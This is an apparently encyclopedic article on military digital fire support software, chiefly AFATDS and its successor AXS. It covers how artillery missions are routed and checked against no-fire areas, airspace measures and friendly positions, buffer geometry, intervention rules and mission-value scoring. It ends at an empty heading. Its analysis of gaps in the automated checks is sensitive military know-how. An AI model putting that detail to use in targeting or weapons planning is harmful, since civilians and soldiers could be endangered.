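# Digital Fire Support Systems and Automated Clearance of Fires

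## Fire missions, control measures and the systems that handle them

Digital fire support systems are software that armies use to plan and direct attacks by artillery, mortars, rockets, aircraft and naval guns. They send a request for fire from the soldier who sees a target to the crew that shoots at it, and they help staff officers choose a weapon. They also check each proposed attack against a stored map of where fire is free, restricted or forbidden. Most of the public record concerns one American system, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which the US Army and Marine Corps have used since the 1990s.

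The stored map matters because artillery crews rarely see what they hit. A howitzer may stand twenty kilometers from its target, with friendly infantry, a neighboring unit's patrol, a hospital or a helicopter somewhere in between. Before the gun fires, someone has to confirm that the attack will not endanger friendly forces or break a restriction. Armies call this work clearance of fires. Software does part of it, and how much it does is relevant to anyone who wants software to keep an autonomous weapon within set limits, because the tasks are similar.

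### From observer to gun

A fire mission is one request to attack one target, together with the processing of that request. Suppose an observer with an infantry company sees enemy vehicles halted at a road junction and sends a message giving the location, a description of the target and the kind of fire wanted. In a digital system, the message has coordinates in fixed fields, so nobody who handles it later has to retype it.

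The message goes to a fire support element, the staff cell that coordinates fires at a maneuver headquarters (that of the infantry or armored unit the guns support). The cell decides whether to attack the target now, and with what. AFATDS gives the mission a score from 0 to 100, called its mission value, and recommends a weapon, but the staff may still refuse the request. Under the U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011), a planner who disapproves a request stops it, notifies everyone concerned and, where possible, finds another means of attack. If aircraft would do the job best but are twenty minutes away, artillery can pin the target down until they arrive.

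The cell also has to find out who else might be near the junction or under the path of the shells, which it does through clearance.

Once the headquarters approves the mission, a fire direction center turns it into orders and firing data. The center decides which guns will fire, which shell and fuze they will use, and how many volleys they will fire. It also computes the propelling charge and the barrel's direction and elevation. The gun crew applies the data, loads and fires on command. The observer watches the rounds land, sends corrections if they miss, and reports the result.

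Real missions often skip or add stops. AFATDS runs at every Army level from the weapons platoon to the corps, and each unit configures the route its missions take. Each unit also sets intervention points, which are rules that make the software hold a mission at a given headquarters until an operator has reviewed it. Because a wrong setting can send a mission past the person who should have seen it, the U.S. Army tells units to rehearse the whole chain before an operation. Units process sample missions from the observer down to the weapon and confirm the mission value, the recommended weapon, the shell and fuze, the coordination requirements, the routing and the intervention points. The most thorough rehearsal uses real vehicles moving over similar terrain, which brigades and battalions can rarely arrange. In the simplest, operators in an assembly area move unit icons across a screen.

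Because AFATDS distributes information automatically, the Army requires safeguards during these rehearsals to keep rehearsal messages apart from real ones and to prevent crews from firing live rounds at rehearsal targets. This requirement implies that a message can travel far through the system before anyone questions it.

### Control measures

A control measure is a line, an area or a volume of airspace that permits or restricts fire for a set period. American doctrine calls most of them fire support coordination measures and puts airspace measures in a separate class, but software handles both in much the same way. Commanders set the measures, and staffs send them to neighboring, higher and lower headquarters as messages, database updates or map overlays.

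Permissive measures speed up an attack by removing the need for further coordination with the headquarters that set them. The standard example is a coordinated fire line. *Joint Fire Support* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019) defines it as a line beyond which artillery and other conventional surface weapons may fire at any time, within the boundaries of the headquarters that drew it, without asking the commander who owns the ground. A brigade or division usually draws the line as close to its own troops as it can without hampering their movement. If the road junction lies beyond the line, the fire support element does not have to call that commander, but it must still coordinate the airspace and follow the rules of engagement and the law of war, which apply on both sides of the line. The Joint Chiefs repeat for several permissive measures that none of them authorizes indiscriminate fire.

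Restrictive measures protect people and places. A no-fire area bars both fire and its effects, so a shell that lands outside the area but throws fragments into it violates the restriction. A unit of any size may set one, using a series of coordinates or a radius around a point. Doctrine allows two exceptions. The headquarters that set the area may approve fire into it one mission at a time, and if an enemy inside the area attacks a friendly unit, that unit's commander may respond with the minimum force needed to defend it. The second exception requires a judgment about immediate danger, which a system cannot make by comparing coordinates.

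In practice, a control measure can be both permissive and restrictive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class the fire support coordination line, which divides much of the work between ground and air commanders, as permissive. But a ground commander must coordinate with the commanders affected before firing beyond it, and an air commander must coordinate with the ground or naval commander on the near side before striking short of it. Whether the line frees or restricts an attack therefore depends on who is attacking. A kill box, a block of ground and air set aside for attacks on surface targets, is designed to free participating aircraft to attack while keeping other aircraft and ground troops out.

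Some measures are also missing from the map. An airspace coordination area is a block or corridor in which friendly aircraft are reasonably safe from friendly shells. A formal one has a floor and a ceiling (300 and 4,000 feet in one sample), a baseline, a width and effective times, all of which a computer can store. The Joint Chiefs note that staffs more often use informal arrangements, which separate aircraft and shells by time, distance or altitude and do not normally appear on maps or overlays. Software cannot check a mission against these arrangements unless someone enters them.

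Much the same goes for civilians. Intelligence staffs keep a no-strike list of protected places and a list of targets that commanders may attack only under restrictions. These lists are not control measures, so the automated check protects a listed hospital only after somebody has drawn an area around it. The joint fires staff has to review the lists and build suitable measures for every fire plan. The Joint Chiefs warn that failing to do so may result in dead or injured civilians near the target.

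### The check, the clearance and the order to fire

People often speak of the software "clearing" a mission. That runs together three acts which doctrine assigns to different hands.

In the automated check, the software compares the mission with the stored control measures, allowing some margin around the aim point for the weapon's effects. It flags the mission if it finds a conflict. If the mission isn't flagged, the software found no conflict in the data it had.

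Clearance is a decision by a headquarters. The U.S. Army manual of 2011 defines it as approving an attack, or obtaining approval for one, inside or outside the supported unit's boundaries. It makes the supported ground commander, whose troops the fire is meant to help, responsible for clearance, not the commander of the guns. This responsibility includes coordinating with other users of the airspace. The Army has since replaced that edition, but its later manuals keep the responsibility with the supported commander. In practice, the commander's fire support element carries out the clearance.

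A commander who wants to fire artillery across a boundary into a neighbor's area needs clearance from the unit that holds the ground where the shells will land. Direct fire, where the gunner sees the target, may cross a boundary without clearance if it is aimed at a specific point that the shooter has positively identified as enemy. Neighbors may agree in advance to give artillery similar freedom, but someone must still clear the airspace every time.

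The order to fire draws on a third kind of authority. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the joint force commander for the operational area has the authority and responsibility to engage targets, may delegate it to subordinates, and sets the conditions through rules of engagement and special instructions. Under those conditions, someone has to do more than check who is where. They also have to identify the target, confirm that attacking it still serves the commander's objectives, and judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

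The road junction shows how the three can differ. Suppose it lies 200 meters from a no-fire area that the neighboring battalion drew around a patrol. The check flags the mission. The fire support element asks the neighbor, who replies that the patrol left an hour ago and approves the attack. The airspace is also free, so the mission is clear. Nobody has overridden anything, because the owner of a measure is entitled to approve fire into it. Then the observer reports a bus of civilians at the junction, and the commander withholds the order. The danger is plainer in the opposite case, where the neighbor never entered the no-fire area in the system and the check passes while the patrol is still there. The headquarters might catch the omission if it makes a radio call.

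Every such call takes time, and both manuals warn that poor or rigid coordination can delay fires and endanger the troops waiting for them. That risk is the main reason for automating as much of the procedure as possible, and it has driven the development of these systems for half a century.

### TACFIRE, AFATDS and their successors

The Army's early artillery computers only did arithmetic, and not always well. In *From Vietnam to the future* (Rogers, 2025), a retired captain who served with the guns in Vietnam recalls that two soldiers could calculate faster than the Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer of the 1960s. The Tactical Fire Direction System (TACFIRE) went further by linking observers, staffs and guns through digital messages. IFSAS served as an interim system between TACFIRE and AFATDS.

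Work on AFATDS began in the mid-1980s at Magnavox in Fort Wayne, Indiana, a business that now belongs to the defense company RTX. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* (2025), its developers built it as a rule-based expert system, a program that applies stored if-then rules to incoming data. This was considered artificial intelligence at the time, but programmers now regard such rules as ordinary software. The design specification called for handling up to 120 requests an hour at a brigade. AFATDS became operational in 1996 with the 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood, Texas. Its use later spread through the Army, the Marine Corps and the Navy's large amphibious ships, and versions from the early 2000s added a module for close air support.

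AFATDS sends missions down to the guns. The Automated Deep Operations Coordination System, ADOCS, developed alongside it and served headquarters that had to agree on targets with one another. It was renamed the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System, JADOCS, when it took on a joint role. The Army has planned to replace it with a Joint Targeting Command and Computing System, meant to coordinate American and allied fires from the battalion to the theater. Inside Defense reported that the Army had asked industry for ideas for software that could handle the volume of fires that American forces in Korea prepare for when they support South Korean artillery, but this request does not establish that a replacement has entered service.

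Allies use their own systems, including Germany's ADLER, France's ATLAS and Britain's FC BISA. AFATDS can exchange data with several allied artillery systems.

The designated successor to AFATDS is the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS). According to Kress and Castillo (2025) in *AFATDS GETS AN UPGRADE*, the Army is replacing AFATDS because it is a single large program, so every change requires an extensive update, and because operators need about 120 hours of training, which the Army wants to cut to 40 or fewer. AXS runs on the Tactical Assault Kit, a government-owned mapping program that many soldiers already know. In July 2024 the developers gave AXS to artillery soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division who had never seen it and asked them to add units, create a target and install plug-ins without instruction. The soldiers mostly managed, and suggested more than 40 improvements. One participant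 called AXS ten times faster than AFATDS, but this is a personal impression relayed by the office building AXS. The tasks Kress and Castillo name tested whether soldiers could find their way around the program, not whether it catches a bad mission.

AXS is also the fires application of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new command system, in which different staffs work from shared data. The 4th Infantry Division is trying out NGC2 for the rest of the Army. On September 17, 2025, at Fort Carson, Colorado, the division fired what Rogers describes as its last round with AFATDS, as it moved all its fires to AXS.

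The ceremony marked the end of AFATDS in one division. Three months later, the Army awarded RTX a $15.4 million contract to upgrade AFATDS, with work due to run until December 2029, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. At the end of 2025, AXS was entering service while AFATDS remained in use and under development. Nearly all the evidence on how automated checks work in practice comes from AFATDS.

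## How the software tests a mission against a control measure

Colonel James Boatner, who oversaw the artillery's data systems for the Army's training command, described the automated check in Field Artillery (2002), the branch's professional journal. AFATDS flags a mission if the fire would fall in another unit's zone, cross a restrictive measure or land short of a permissive one. The operator sees a yellow marker, and a coordination request goes to the unit that set the measure. Boatner called this comparison a "doctrinal clearance of fires check", although it is only one part of clearance.

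### Points, areas and lines

Boatner gave the rule in words, but it can also be expressed geometrically. The software draws a disc around the aim point, with a radius equal to a buffer distance, r, that allows for the weapon's effects. A no-fire area is a closed shape, and a mission violates it if the disc overlaps the shape, which happens when the shortest distance from the aim point to the area is r or less. If the no-fire area is a circle of radius R whose center is at distance d from the aim point, the software flags the mission when d ≤ R + r. For a polygon, it checks whether the aim point lies inside and, if not, measures the distance to the nearest edge.

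The road junction in the earlier example is 200 meters from a neighbor's no-fire area. With a buffer of 300 meters, the disc overlaps the area and the software flags the mission. With a buffer of 150 meters, the mission passes, even though the enemy vehicles and the friendly patrol are in the same places as before.

Because a line does not enclose an area, the software has to work out which side of it the aim point is on. It passes fire beyond a coordinated fire line and flags fire short of it. But if an observer aims 100 meters beyond the line and the buffer is 300 meters, the buffer disc around the aim point reaches 200 meters back over the line toward friendly troops. Boatner defined the buffer as the distance that determines whether a violation has occurred, so the software should flag this mission, but he did not work through such a case.

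The software checks for fire into another unit's zone differently. It stores each zone of responsibility as an area with an owner and compares that owner with the observer's unit. Boatner mentioned the buffer only in connection with control measures. He did not say what happened when a target lay 100 meters inside the observer's own zone and the buffer disc extended into the neighbor's.

Six years earlier, in Field Artillery (1996), Colonel Raymond Odierno and Major Thomas Swingle of the 1st Cavalry Division had described the buffer differently, with the fire support element setting buffer distances around the control measures. For one weapon and one measure, both methods give the same result, because an aim point lies within a distance r of an area exactly when a disc of radius r around that point touches the area. The results can differ once the distances vary, because a margin attached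 to the weapon can be wider for rockets than for cannon, while one attached to the measure can be wider around a hospital than around an empty depot, whatever the weapon. The design may have changed between 1996 and 2002, or Odierno and Swingle may have been describing it loosely.

The test also depends on time. Boatner specified that AFATDS compares missions with *current* measures, so a no-fire area that expires at noon should not stop a mission at 12:05. Odierno and Swingle's division loaded the measures for contingency plans ahead of time, and subordinate units put them into effect when needed, so a database could hold measures that were not yet in effect. Suppose a no-fire area takes effect at 14:00 to cover a patrol, and the software checks a mission at 13:57 whose rounds will land at 14:02. A comparison with the measures in effect at 13:57 would find no conflict. To catch this one,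 the software would have to use the expected time of impact or repeat the check just before firing, and Boatner mentioned neither.

The result can also depend on which unit's computer runs the check, because units enter the buffer distances when they set up the software. If a battalion uses 300 meters and its brigade uses 600, a mission aimed 400 meters from a no-fire area passes at the battalion but is flagged at the brigade. Boatner urged units to agree on common settings and distribute them digitally or on a disk.

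### How wide a buffer

An Army guide from February 2001 recommended a buffer of 300 meters for cannon and rockets and 500 meters for air attacks, as Boatner reported in Field Artillery. The 4th Infantry Division, the Army's first "digitized" division, used larger buffers in an exercise at Fort Hood, Texas, the same year. Its artillery commander set 600 meters for cannon and 2,000 meters for Multiple Launch Rocket System (MLRS) rockets because the rules of engagement for populated urban areas were very restrictive.

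Such changes to the buffer distance r have a larger effect than the distances suggest, since area grows with the square of the radius. Suppose a no-fire area is a circle with a radius of 500 meters around a village. The software flags any aim point within 500 + r meters of the center. The flagged circle covers about 2.0 square kilometers with a buffer of 300 meters, 3.8 with 600 meters, and 19.6 with 2,000 meters. The no-fire area itself covers less than 0.8 square kilometers, so at the widest setting about 96 percent of the flagged ground lies outside it.

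By the same arithmetic, the flagged area for any shape without inward bends is A + Pr + πr², where A is the shape's area and P its perimeter. A hypothetical town of one kilometer by two would produce flags over about 4.1, 6.7 and 26.6 square kilometers with the three buffers. Because of the perimeter term, a long strip along a road produces more flagged ground than a compact block of the same area.

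Colonel Charles Allen, who commanded the division's artillery, wrote in the same issue of Field Artillery that the division drew more than 400 no-fire and restricted fire areas around towns and protected sites. If 400 areas all resembled the invented village and none overlapped, a 600-meter buffer would flag aim points across about 1,520 square kilometers. A 2,000-meter buffer would flag them across about 7,850 square kilometers, equal to a square almost 90 kilometers on a side. In practice, many of the enlarged circles would overlap, which would lower both totals but leave few gaps between neighboring villages.

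Whether a wide buffer is wasteful depends on how far the weapon can do harm. Suppose fragments and stray rounds endanger people up to 400 meters from the aim point. The three buffers then divide the ground around the invented village as follows, in square kilometers.

| Buffer | Aim points flagged | Dangerous aim points that pass | Harmless aim points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
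| 600 m | 3.8 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 m | 19.6 | 0 | 17.1 |

Only a buffer equal to the weapon's true reach would avoid both kinds of error, and that reach varies with the shell, the range and the accuracy of the target's location. Shells also scatter more along the line of fire than across it, so a disc cannot match the true reach in every direction. Whoever sets the buffer is therefore choosing which error to make more often, and Boatner was right to include it among the settings that commanders should approve themselves.

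The table shows the share of the map that raised a flag, but missions are not spread evenly across the map. In the 2001 exercise, the opposing force put its weapons and troops in built-up areas, where the division had drawn its control measures. The share of missions that raised a flag could therefore have been much higher than the share of the map.

Boatner reported that the wide buffers generated many more requests, while civilian casualties stayed at a minimum and the brigade commanders felt that their fires were still responsive. He gave no counts. He also reported no comparison with the recommended 300 meters, so readers can't separate the effect of the buffers from that of the 400 areas and the strict rules of engagement. The exercise used Balkan terrain but took place in Texas, so the civilians must have been simulated. Boatner was also responsible for the system he was describing.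 The increase in requests follows from the geometry, but only his account supports the claim about casualties.

Allen acknowledged that some people thought the division had too many areas and that these slowed its fires unacceptably. He answered that even fire in self-defense has to be proportionate and deliberate. But he also described several unnecessary stops, in which AFATDS flagged a mission against a town and the civil affairs staff then reported that the inhabitants had left or that only enemy troops remained. Allen concluded that regular updates to the areas would have prevented some of these stops. A narrower buffer would not have helped, because the targets were inside areas that no longer had anyone to protect.

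### The path of the round

A disc on the ground covers only the end of a shell's flight. The software needs a separate test for the rest of the path, which may cross airspace that helicopters, drones or jets are using.

Hughes (1995) gave an early description of such a test in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*. In his scenario, a corps headquarters receives the location of an enemy surface-to-surface missile, and AFATDS pairs the target with a friendly missile. That missile's path violates an air corridor that Army liaison staff at the air operations center have entered in the system, so the operator sees an amber warning that the mission needs coordination. Hughes wrote shortly after the first version of AFATDS had finished operational testing, but he described how the planners intended the system to work and reported no results from that testing.

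A shell violates an airspace measure if it passes over the measure's footprint on the map, at a height between the measure's floor and ceiling, while the measure is in force. Software that checked only map position would flag every shell that passed over the footprint, regardless of height.

A simplified example shows how much the height matters. A gun fires at a target 20 kilometers away with its barrel at 45 degrees. Without air resistance, the shell's height x kilometers from the gun is x(1 − x/20) kilometers, which peaks at 5 kilometers halfway. If an air corridor with a ceiling of 4,000 feet (about 1.2 kilometers) crosses the line of fire at the halfway point, the shell clears it by almost 4 kilometers. The shell is below 4,000 feet only over the first and last 1.3 kilometers, so the corridor causes a conflict only if it runs close to the gun or the target.

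Now the crew lowers the barrel to 20 degrees and uses a stronger charge to reach the same target. The shell peaks at 1.8 kilometers and stays below the corridor's ceiling over the first and last 4.3 kilometers. A corridor 3 kilometers from the gun was safe in the first case, but the shell flies through it in the second.

The fire direction center normally computes the charge and elevation after a headquarters has approved the mission. A headquarters that wants to check the airspace before approving must therefore estimate the path or leave enough room for every trajectory the guns might use.

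The older artillery computers had the same problem. Major Alford Williams, also writing in the 2002 issue of Field Artillery, explained that AFATDS had until then concentrated on choosing weapons and had left firing data to separate computers. The one for rockets, called the fire direction system, checked each mission against control measures and air corridors. It also checked for "down-range mask" violations, where high ground or another obstacle blocks the rocket's path. But it sent the launcher only the target information, and the launcher computed the ballistic solution itself. The airspace check must therefore have used an approximation of the path.

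Version 6 of AFATDS, due in April 2002, was to replace these machines and compute firing data itself, using a NATO library of ballistic routines for cannon. Williams promised that it would provide their essential capabilities, presumably including the airspace check, but cautioned that it did not perform every task in exactly the same way.

Whether a shell violates an airspace measure by crossing it is also a question of doctrine, which a trajectory calculation cannot settle. Experienced air operations officers, writing for the Air Land Sea Application Center, admitted that they had long thought these measures protected orbiting aircraft from artillery and rockets. They found that they were wrong and that the measures had more than 160 different usages. The designers therefore have to give each type of measure its own rule, because blocking every crossing would stop missions that doctrine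 allows and ignoring them all would miss real conflicts. The staff also has to enter the right type.

One way around this difficulty is to protect aircraft with a measure that does restrict fire. A screen image that Allen published in 2002 shows restricted fire areas over the positions from which Apache helicopters were to attack. AFATDS could check a target against these areas beneath the helicopters without computing any path.

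The Army's newest airspace software, the Realtime Airspace Management Suite (RAMS), attempts the full problem with live data. *When Seconds Count* (Ballew, 2026) describes its use by soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, as part of the NGC2 system. RAMS combines airspace measures, fires, flight corridors and reported unit positions on one screen, and applies "physics-based analysis" to keep aircraft, drones and artillery trajectories apart. Ballew wrote that drones had yet to be included across the division's planning. The Army says RAMS saves a lot of time, but the paper does not report how many conflicts it caught or missed, or how much room it leaves around a trajectory.

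### What raised no flag in 2002

Some items on an AFATDS screen looked like restrictions but had no effect on the check. Boatner listed boundaries, the line that traces the most forward friendly troops, and the symbols of friendly units, none of which caused a coordination request.

Doctrine forbids artillery fire across a boundary without clearance. AFATDS applied this rule, but it determined who owned the ground from the zones of responsibility, not from the boundaries. If a staff drew a boundary without building the matching zone, the operator saw a line, but the software had no record of a neighboring unit beyond it.

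The automated check omitted friendly units, so an operator might have a friendly company's symbol inside the buffer around a target and still receive no flag. To bring the company into the check, someone had to draw a no-fire area around it and move the area whenever the company moved. In the same issue of the journal, Allen praised AFATDS for displaying an entire attack in real time, with aircraft on their routes, launchers, air corridors and lines from the launchers to their targets. An attentive operator could have spotted a danger on that display, but the automated check did not use most of the information shown.

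AFATDS also treated a mission as cleared if an observer called for fire into his own unit's zone, on the presumption that he had coordinated it or had "eyes on" the enemy. This is reasonable, since the observer is usually the person closest to the target, but someone who can see enemy vehicles at a junction may not be able to see a friendly squad behind the next house. If a staff built zones only for whole battalions, an observer from one company could also call for fire on another company's ground within the same zone, and AFATDS would still treat the mission as cleared.

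The presumption applied only to ownership of the ground. A no-fire area inside the observer's own zone still produced a flag, and the 4th Infantry Division relied on this when it drew such areas around the towns where it was fighting.

| Item | Effect on a mission, according to the 1995 and 2002 articles |
|---|---|
| No-fire area or other restrictive measure | Flag if the target and its buffer violate it |
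| Permissive line | Flag if the target is short of it |
| Another unit's zone of responsibility | Flag |
| Observer's own zone | No flag for ownership of the ground |
| Air corridor | Warning for a missile's path in the AFATDS design of 1995; check by the separate rocket computer in 2002 |
| High ground in a rocket's path | Check by the separate rocket computer |
| Boundary drawn on the map | None |
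| Trace of the most forward friendly troops | None |
| Friendly unit symbol | None, though Boatner expected a later version to add a check |

AFATDS applied other filters to the same missions. It could pick out targets that duplicated others, failed the unit's selection standards or belonged to a type the commander had excluded. Commanders could also bar a unit from firing particular combinations of shell and fuze. These filters helped to decide whether a target was worth attacking and with what, but they did not compare the target's location with the positions of friendly troops or civilians.

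### Adding friendly positions

Boatner expected a future version of AFATDS to check friendly positions once the live feed from FBCB2 had matured. FBCB2 was a network of vehicle computers that reported each vehicle's position. The war in Iraq began about a year after his article appeared and quickly brought changes.

*Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes the changes, based on interviews with the Army's program manager and with Raytheon, the contractor. Users sent in 107 comments after the invasion, and one of the resulting software updates added position data from Blue Force Tracking, the general name for devices that report the location of friendly units. AFATDS had previously displayed friendly units only if their own systems contributed to the fire support network. According to AFCEA, the new data allowed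 "more rapid safety checks" against friendly fire, and version 6.4 was to add more automated processes for the same purpose.

A safety check here could mean that up-to-date symbols on the screen help a person notice friendly troops near a target. It could also mean that the software measures the distance from each symbol to the aim point and holds the mission if the distance is too short. The reference to automated processes suggests that version 6.4 did some of this automated checking, but neither the program manager nor the contractor gave the rule, the buffer or any test results, and both had an interest in presenting the upgrade favorably.

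Any such check is limited by the age of the positions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* reported that troops using FBCB2 in the Iraq war saw their own position update on the map within 10 to 15 seconds, but the positions of other friendly forces took several minutes. A unit may have moved in that time, so to be safe, the software would have to add the distance it could have covered. This widens the buffer from r to r + vt, where v is the unit's speed and t is the age of the report.

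The addition can be much larger than the original buffer. A vehicle traveling at 30 kilometers an hour covers 1,500 meters in three minutes. A 300-meter buffer would have to grow to 1,800 meters, which would increase the flagged area around the vehicle's last known position from 0.3 to about 10 square kilometers. For a foot patrol at 4 kilometers an hour, the addition would be only 200 meters. A single buffer for all friendly units would therefore be too small for moving vehicles or needlessly large for infantry. AFCEA's interviewees did not explain how AFATDS handled the difference.

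Raytheon's Steven Bohan told AFCEA that a longer-term goal for AFATDS was to offer such checks as a service to other software. A soldier using FBCB2 could then ask whether it was safe to engage a target, and whether there was a problem with friendly forces or a no-strike location. The check Boatner described covered a no-strike location only if staff had drawn an area around it.

### AFATDS and AXS today

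The 2002 list of tests is too old to describe the current software. AFATDS has gone through many updates since then and is due for more. AXS is a new program, and its developers have had to decide which of the old checks to rebuild and where to put them.

According to DefenseScoop's *Army taking modular, microservice approach to next-generation fires system*, the Army planned AXS in three versions, for fire support, tactical fire direction and technical fire direction. The test against areas and lines fits best in the fire support version, which headquarters use to coordinate missions. The technical fire direction version computes the data for the guns, including the exact trajectory. Unless it passes that trajectory to the fire support version before a headquarters approves the mission, AXS will have the same sequencing problem as the older systems.

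*Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread* reported that, at the direction of senior leaders, developers of the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) had shifted their focus from coordination functions, such as creating a target, to the functions that send a mission to a launcher. AXS, which had previously worked only in simulation, then launched a rocket. The launch proved that a mission could travel through AXS to a weapon, but it did not test whether AXS would hold a mission that violated a control measure. That test would require deliberately entering such a mission.

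*Armaments Center's zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches* (Arnold, Hardin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent account of the program, also does not list the violations that AXS checks for. It describes how the Army's Armaments Center develops AXS with industry and delivers new capabilities every three months, and it mentions automated testing and live-fire experiments. The center has also built a ballistics library as an American alternative to the NATO routines, and this library can run by itself or as an online service. If the airspace check and the guns' firing data both came from that library, the check could use the actual trajectory instead of an estimate. The paper does not report such a link.

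In 2001, the 4th Infantry Division set 2,000-meter buffers in AFATDS. Rogers reported that the division began moving all its fires to AXS in 2025. Its staff need to know which control measures the new software tests, what buffers it applies and whether it also tests missions against friendly positions. Because a new release comes out every three months, they need to check again after each update.

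## Which missions stop for a person

In AFATDS, whether anyone looks at a mission depends on the intervention points, or rules, that each unit sets. Comparing the mission with the stored map does not by itself determine this. A mission that matches none of a unit's rules moves on automatically. If it matches none anywhere on its route, it can reach the guns before anyone on a staff has read it.

### What a rule can pick out

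In Field Artillery in 2002, Boatner listed the criteria that a unit could put into a rule, alone or in combination.

| Criterion | Missions that a rule could hold |
|---|---|
| Precedence | "Immediate" missions, or those to fire "as acquired" |
| Mission type | Smoke, illumination, suppression |
| Munition | Those that use a particular kind of shell |
| Target type | Command posts, or any other category |
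| Attack option | Those for mortars, cannon, rockets, helicopters, aircraft or naval guns |
| Filter result | Duplicates, excluded targets, missions that require coordination |
| Result of the analysis | Those that AFATDS recommends denying |
| Battle area | Close, deep or rear |

This list omits mission value, but Boatner used it in his own example of a rule, and Odierno and Swingle had named it as a criterion in *Field Artillery* in 1996.

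Precedence is the order of attack. The commander's target list marks each important type of target as "immediate", "as acquired" or "planned". Immediate targets come before nearly everything else, followed by "as acquired" targets in order of their mission value. The list does not mention civilians, so a rule can account for them only through the coordination filter and the areas drawn to protect them.

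When a mission matches a rule, AFATDS opens an intervention window that shows the recommended attack option and all the alternatives. The operator can accept the recommendation, reject it or change it. Odierno and Swingle gave a fuller list of choices: let the mission continue, deny it, give it to a different weapon, or ask a higher headquarters for additional fires. Williams explained in 2002 that once AFATDS could compute firing data, an operator could also change the technical solution and have the software recalculate the mission before sending it to the guns.

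AFATDS could also let a person review a request without holding it up. Williams described how it handled urgent requests for air support in Field Artillery (2001). The request went up the chain of command without stopping, and each headquarters on the way received a copy. If the staff there did nothing, that counted as consent. If they saw a problem, they sent a denial to both the unit that had asked and the center that controlled the aircraft. This method adds no delay unless somebody objects, but the objection has to arrive before the attack does. That is realistic when the aircraft are twenty minutes away, but much less so when a howitzer is already loaded.

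The developers planned something similar for artillery. In 1996, Majors John Ellis and Daniel McCormick wrote in Field Artillery that a version due in 1998 would let commanders follow missions passively, much as they had by radio, or switch to an active mode to stop, start or modify a mission in progress.

### How AFATDS computes mission value

AFATDS does not process missions in the order in which they arrive but puts those with the highest mission value at the head of the queue. Four things can count toward the value, and two officers of the 4th Infantry Division, Chief Warrant Officer Eric Moran and Lieutenant Colonel Dominic Swayne, explained in Field Artillery where the numbers come from:

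- The target type has whatever score the commander's target list gives it.
- Priority of fires depends on who is asking, because commanders usually promise one unit first call on the guns.
- A target earns points for its location if it lies in an area of interest, a piece of ground that the staff has marked for special attention.
- A mission can also earn points because it came from a list of on-call targets prepared in advance.

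The staff either ranks these four or gives them weights. Boatner published a sample screen with weights of 70 percent for target type, 20 for priority of fires, 10 for area of interest and nothing for on-call targets. If T, P and A are the scores for the first three, each from 0 to 100, the mission value is

V = 0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1A

Suppose an observer with the leading battalion reports a rocket launcher. The launcher scores 90 for its type, 100 for the battalion's priority, and 0 for location because it is outside every area of interest. Its value is 63 + 20 + 0 = 83. An observer from another battalion reports supply trucks, which score 40, 50 and 0. Their value is 28 + 10 + 0 = 38.

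Under Boatner's example rule, AFATDS holds every "as acquired" mission with a value below 50. If both of these missions are "as acquired", AFATDS sends the attack on the launcher onward and holds the attack on the trucks, which has a value of 38, until an operator approves it. If the target list had marked trucks as immediate, AFATDS would have sent that mission onward too, because the rule does not apply to immediate missions.

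The unit that reports a target can matter as much as the target itself. Suppose a target's type scores 60 and the target lies outside any area of interest. Its value is 62 if the unit with top priority reports it, so the mission passes, but 42 if a unit with no priority does, so the mission waits for a person. When the commander shifts priority from one battalion to another during a battle, some missions that used to wait will start to pass, although nobody has changed the intervention rule.

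Mission value also limits the choice of weapon. The sample screen set a minimum value of 10 for mortars, 20 for cannon, 30 for rockets and missiles, and 35 for aircraft, helicopters and naval guns. The trucks, at 38, qualify for all of them. A mission valued at 25 could get only mortars or cannon. These minimums keep scarce weapons for more important targets.

A mission's value does not reflect the danger to friendly troops or civilians. The mission against the rocket launcher would still have a value of 83 if the launcher were parked beside a school. A rule that holds low-value missions saves ammunition, but it does not necessarily hold the missions most likely to hurt friendly troops or civilians. It leaves their protection to the rule on coordination.

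Even as a measure of worth, a threshold such as 50 means little until the staff has compared it with the target list. In Moran and Swayne's sample list, ten kinds of enemy artillery equipment scored from 91 to 100. If Boatner's formula used those scores directly, the lowest would contribute almost 64 points by itself, so a threshold of 50 would never hold a mission against any of this equipment. The 4th Infantry Division dealt with this by running practice missions through AFATDS during planning and setting its thresholds from the resulting values.

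### One mission through a brigade

Boatner showed how a brigade might divide the work. In the earlier example of enemy vehicles at the road junction, AFATDS might find no conflict with a control measure and recommend cannon.

The observer's request goes first to the fire support element of the infantry or armored battalion. The rules there hold three kinds of mission for a person: missions for mortars, missions that require coordination and missions that AFATDS recommends denying. This mission is none of these, so the software forwards it to the brigade's fire support element. The brigade's rules hold missions for rockets, aircraft and naval guns, as well as those that require coordination or that AFATDS recommends denying. The mission is none of these either, so AFATDS automatically sends an order to fire to the artillery battalion that supports the brigade.

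The artillery battalion holds every cannon mission, so an operator has to approve this one before it goes to the firing unit. The firing unit holds only missions recommended for denial, so it doesn't hold this one, and its soldiers carry out the order.

| Headquarters | No conflict found | Conflict with a control measure |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion fire support element | Passes automatically | **Operator must act** |
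| Brigade fire support element | Passes automatically | Rule for coordination applies here too |
| Artillery battalion | **Operator must act** | **Operator must act** |
| Firing unit | Carries out the order | Carries out the order |

Boatner did not explain whether an approval at the battalion would also satisfy the brigade's rule, or whether the brigade's operator would have to review the flagged mission again.

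The arrangement gives each weapon one main reviewer, close to the people who know its ammunition and condition. A mortar mission stops for review at the battalion, and a rocket mission at the brigade. Boatner allowed for a second review in some cases. The brigade might want to approve a cannon mission from a unit without priority of fires, and the artillery battalion might want to check any mission that used a scarce type of shell.

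Fire support elements clear fires for the supported commander, but neither the battalion's nor the brigade's element looked at the unflagged cannon mission in this example. The only operator who reviewed the attack worked for the artillery. The fire support elements had contributed earlier, by entering the control measures and writing the rules.

### Management by exception

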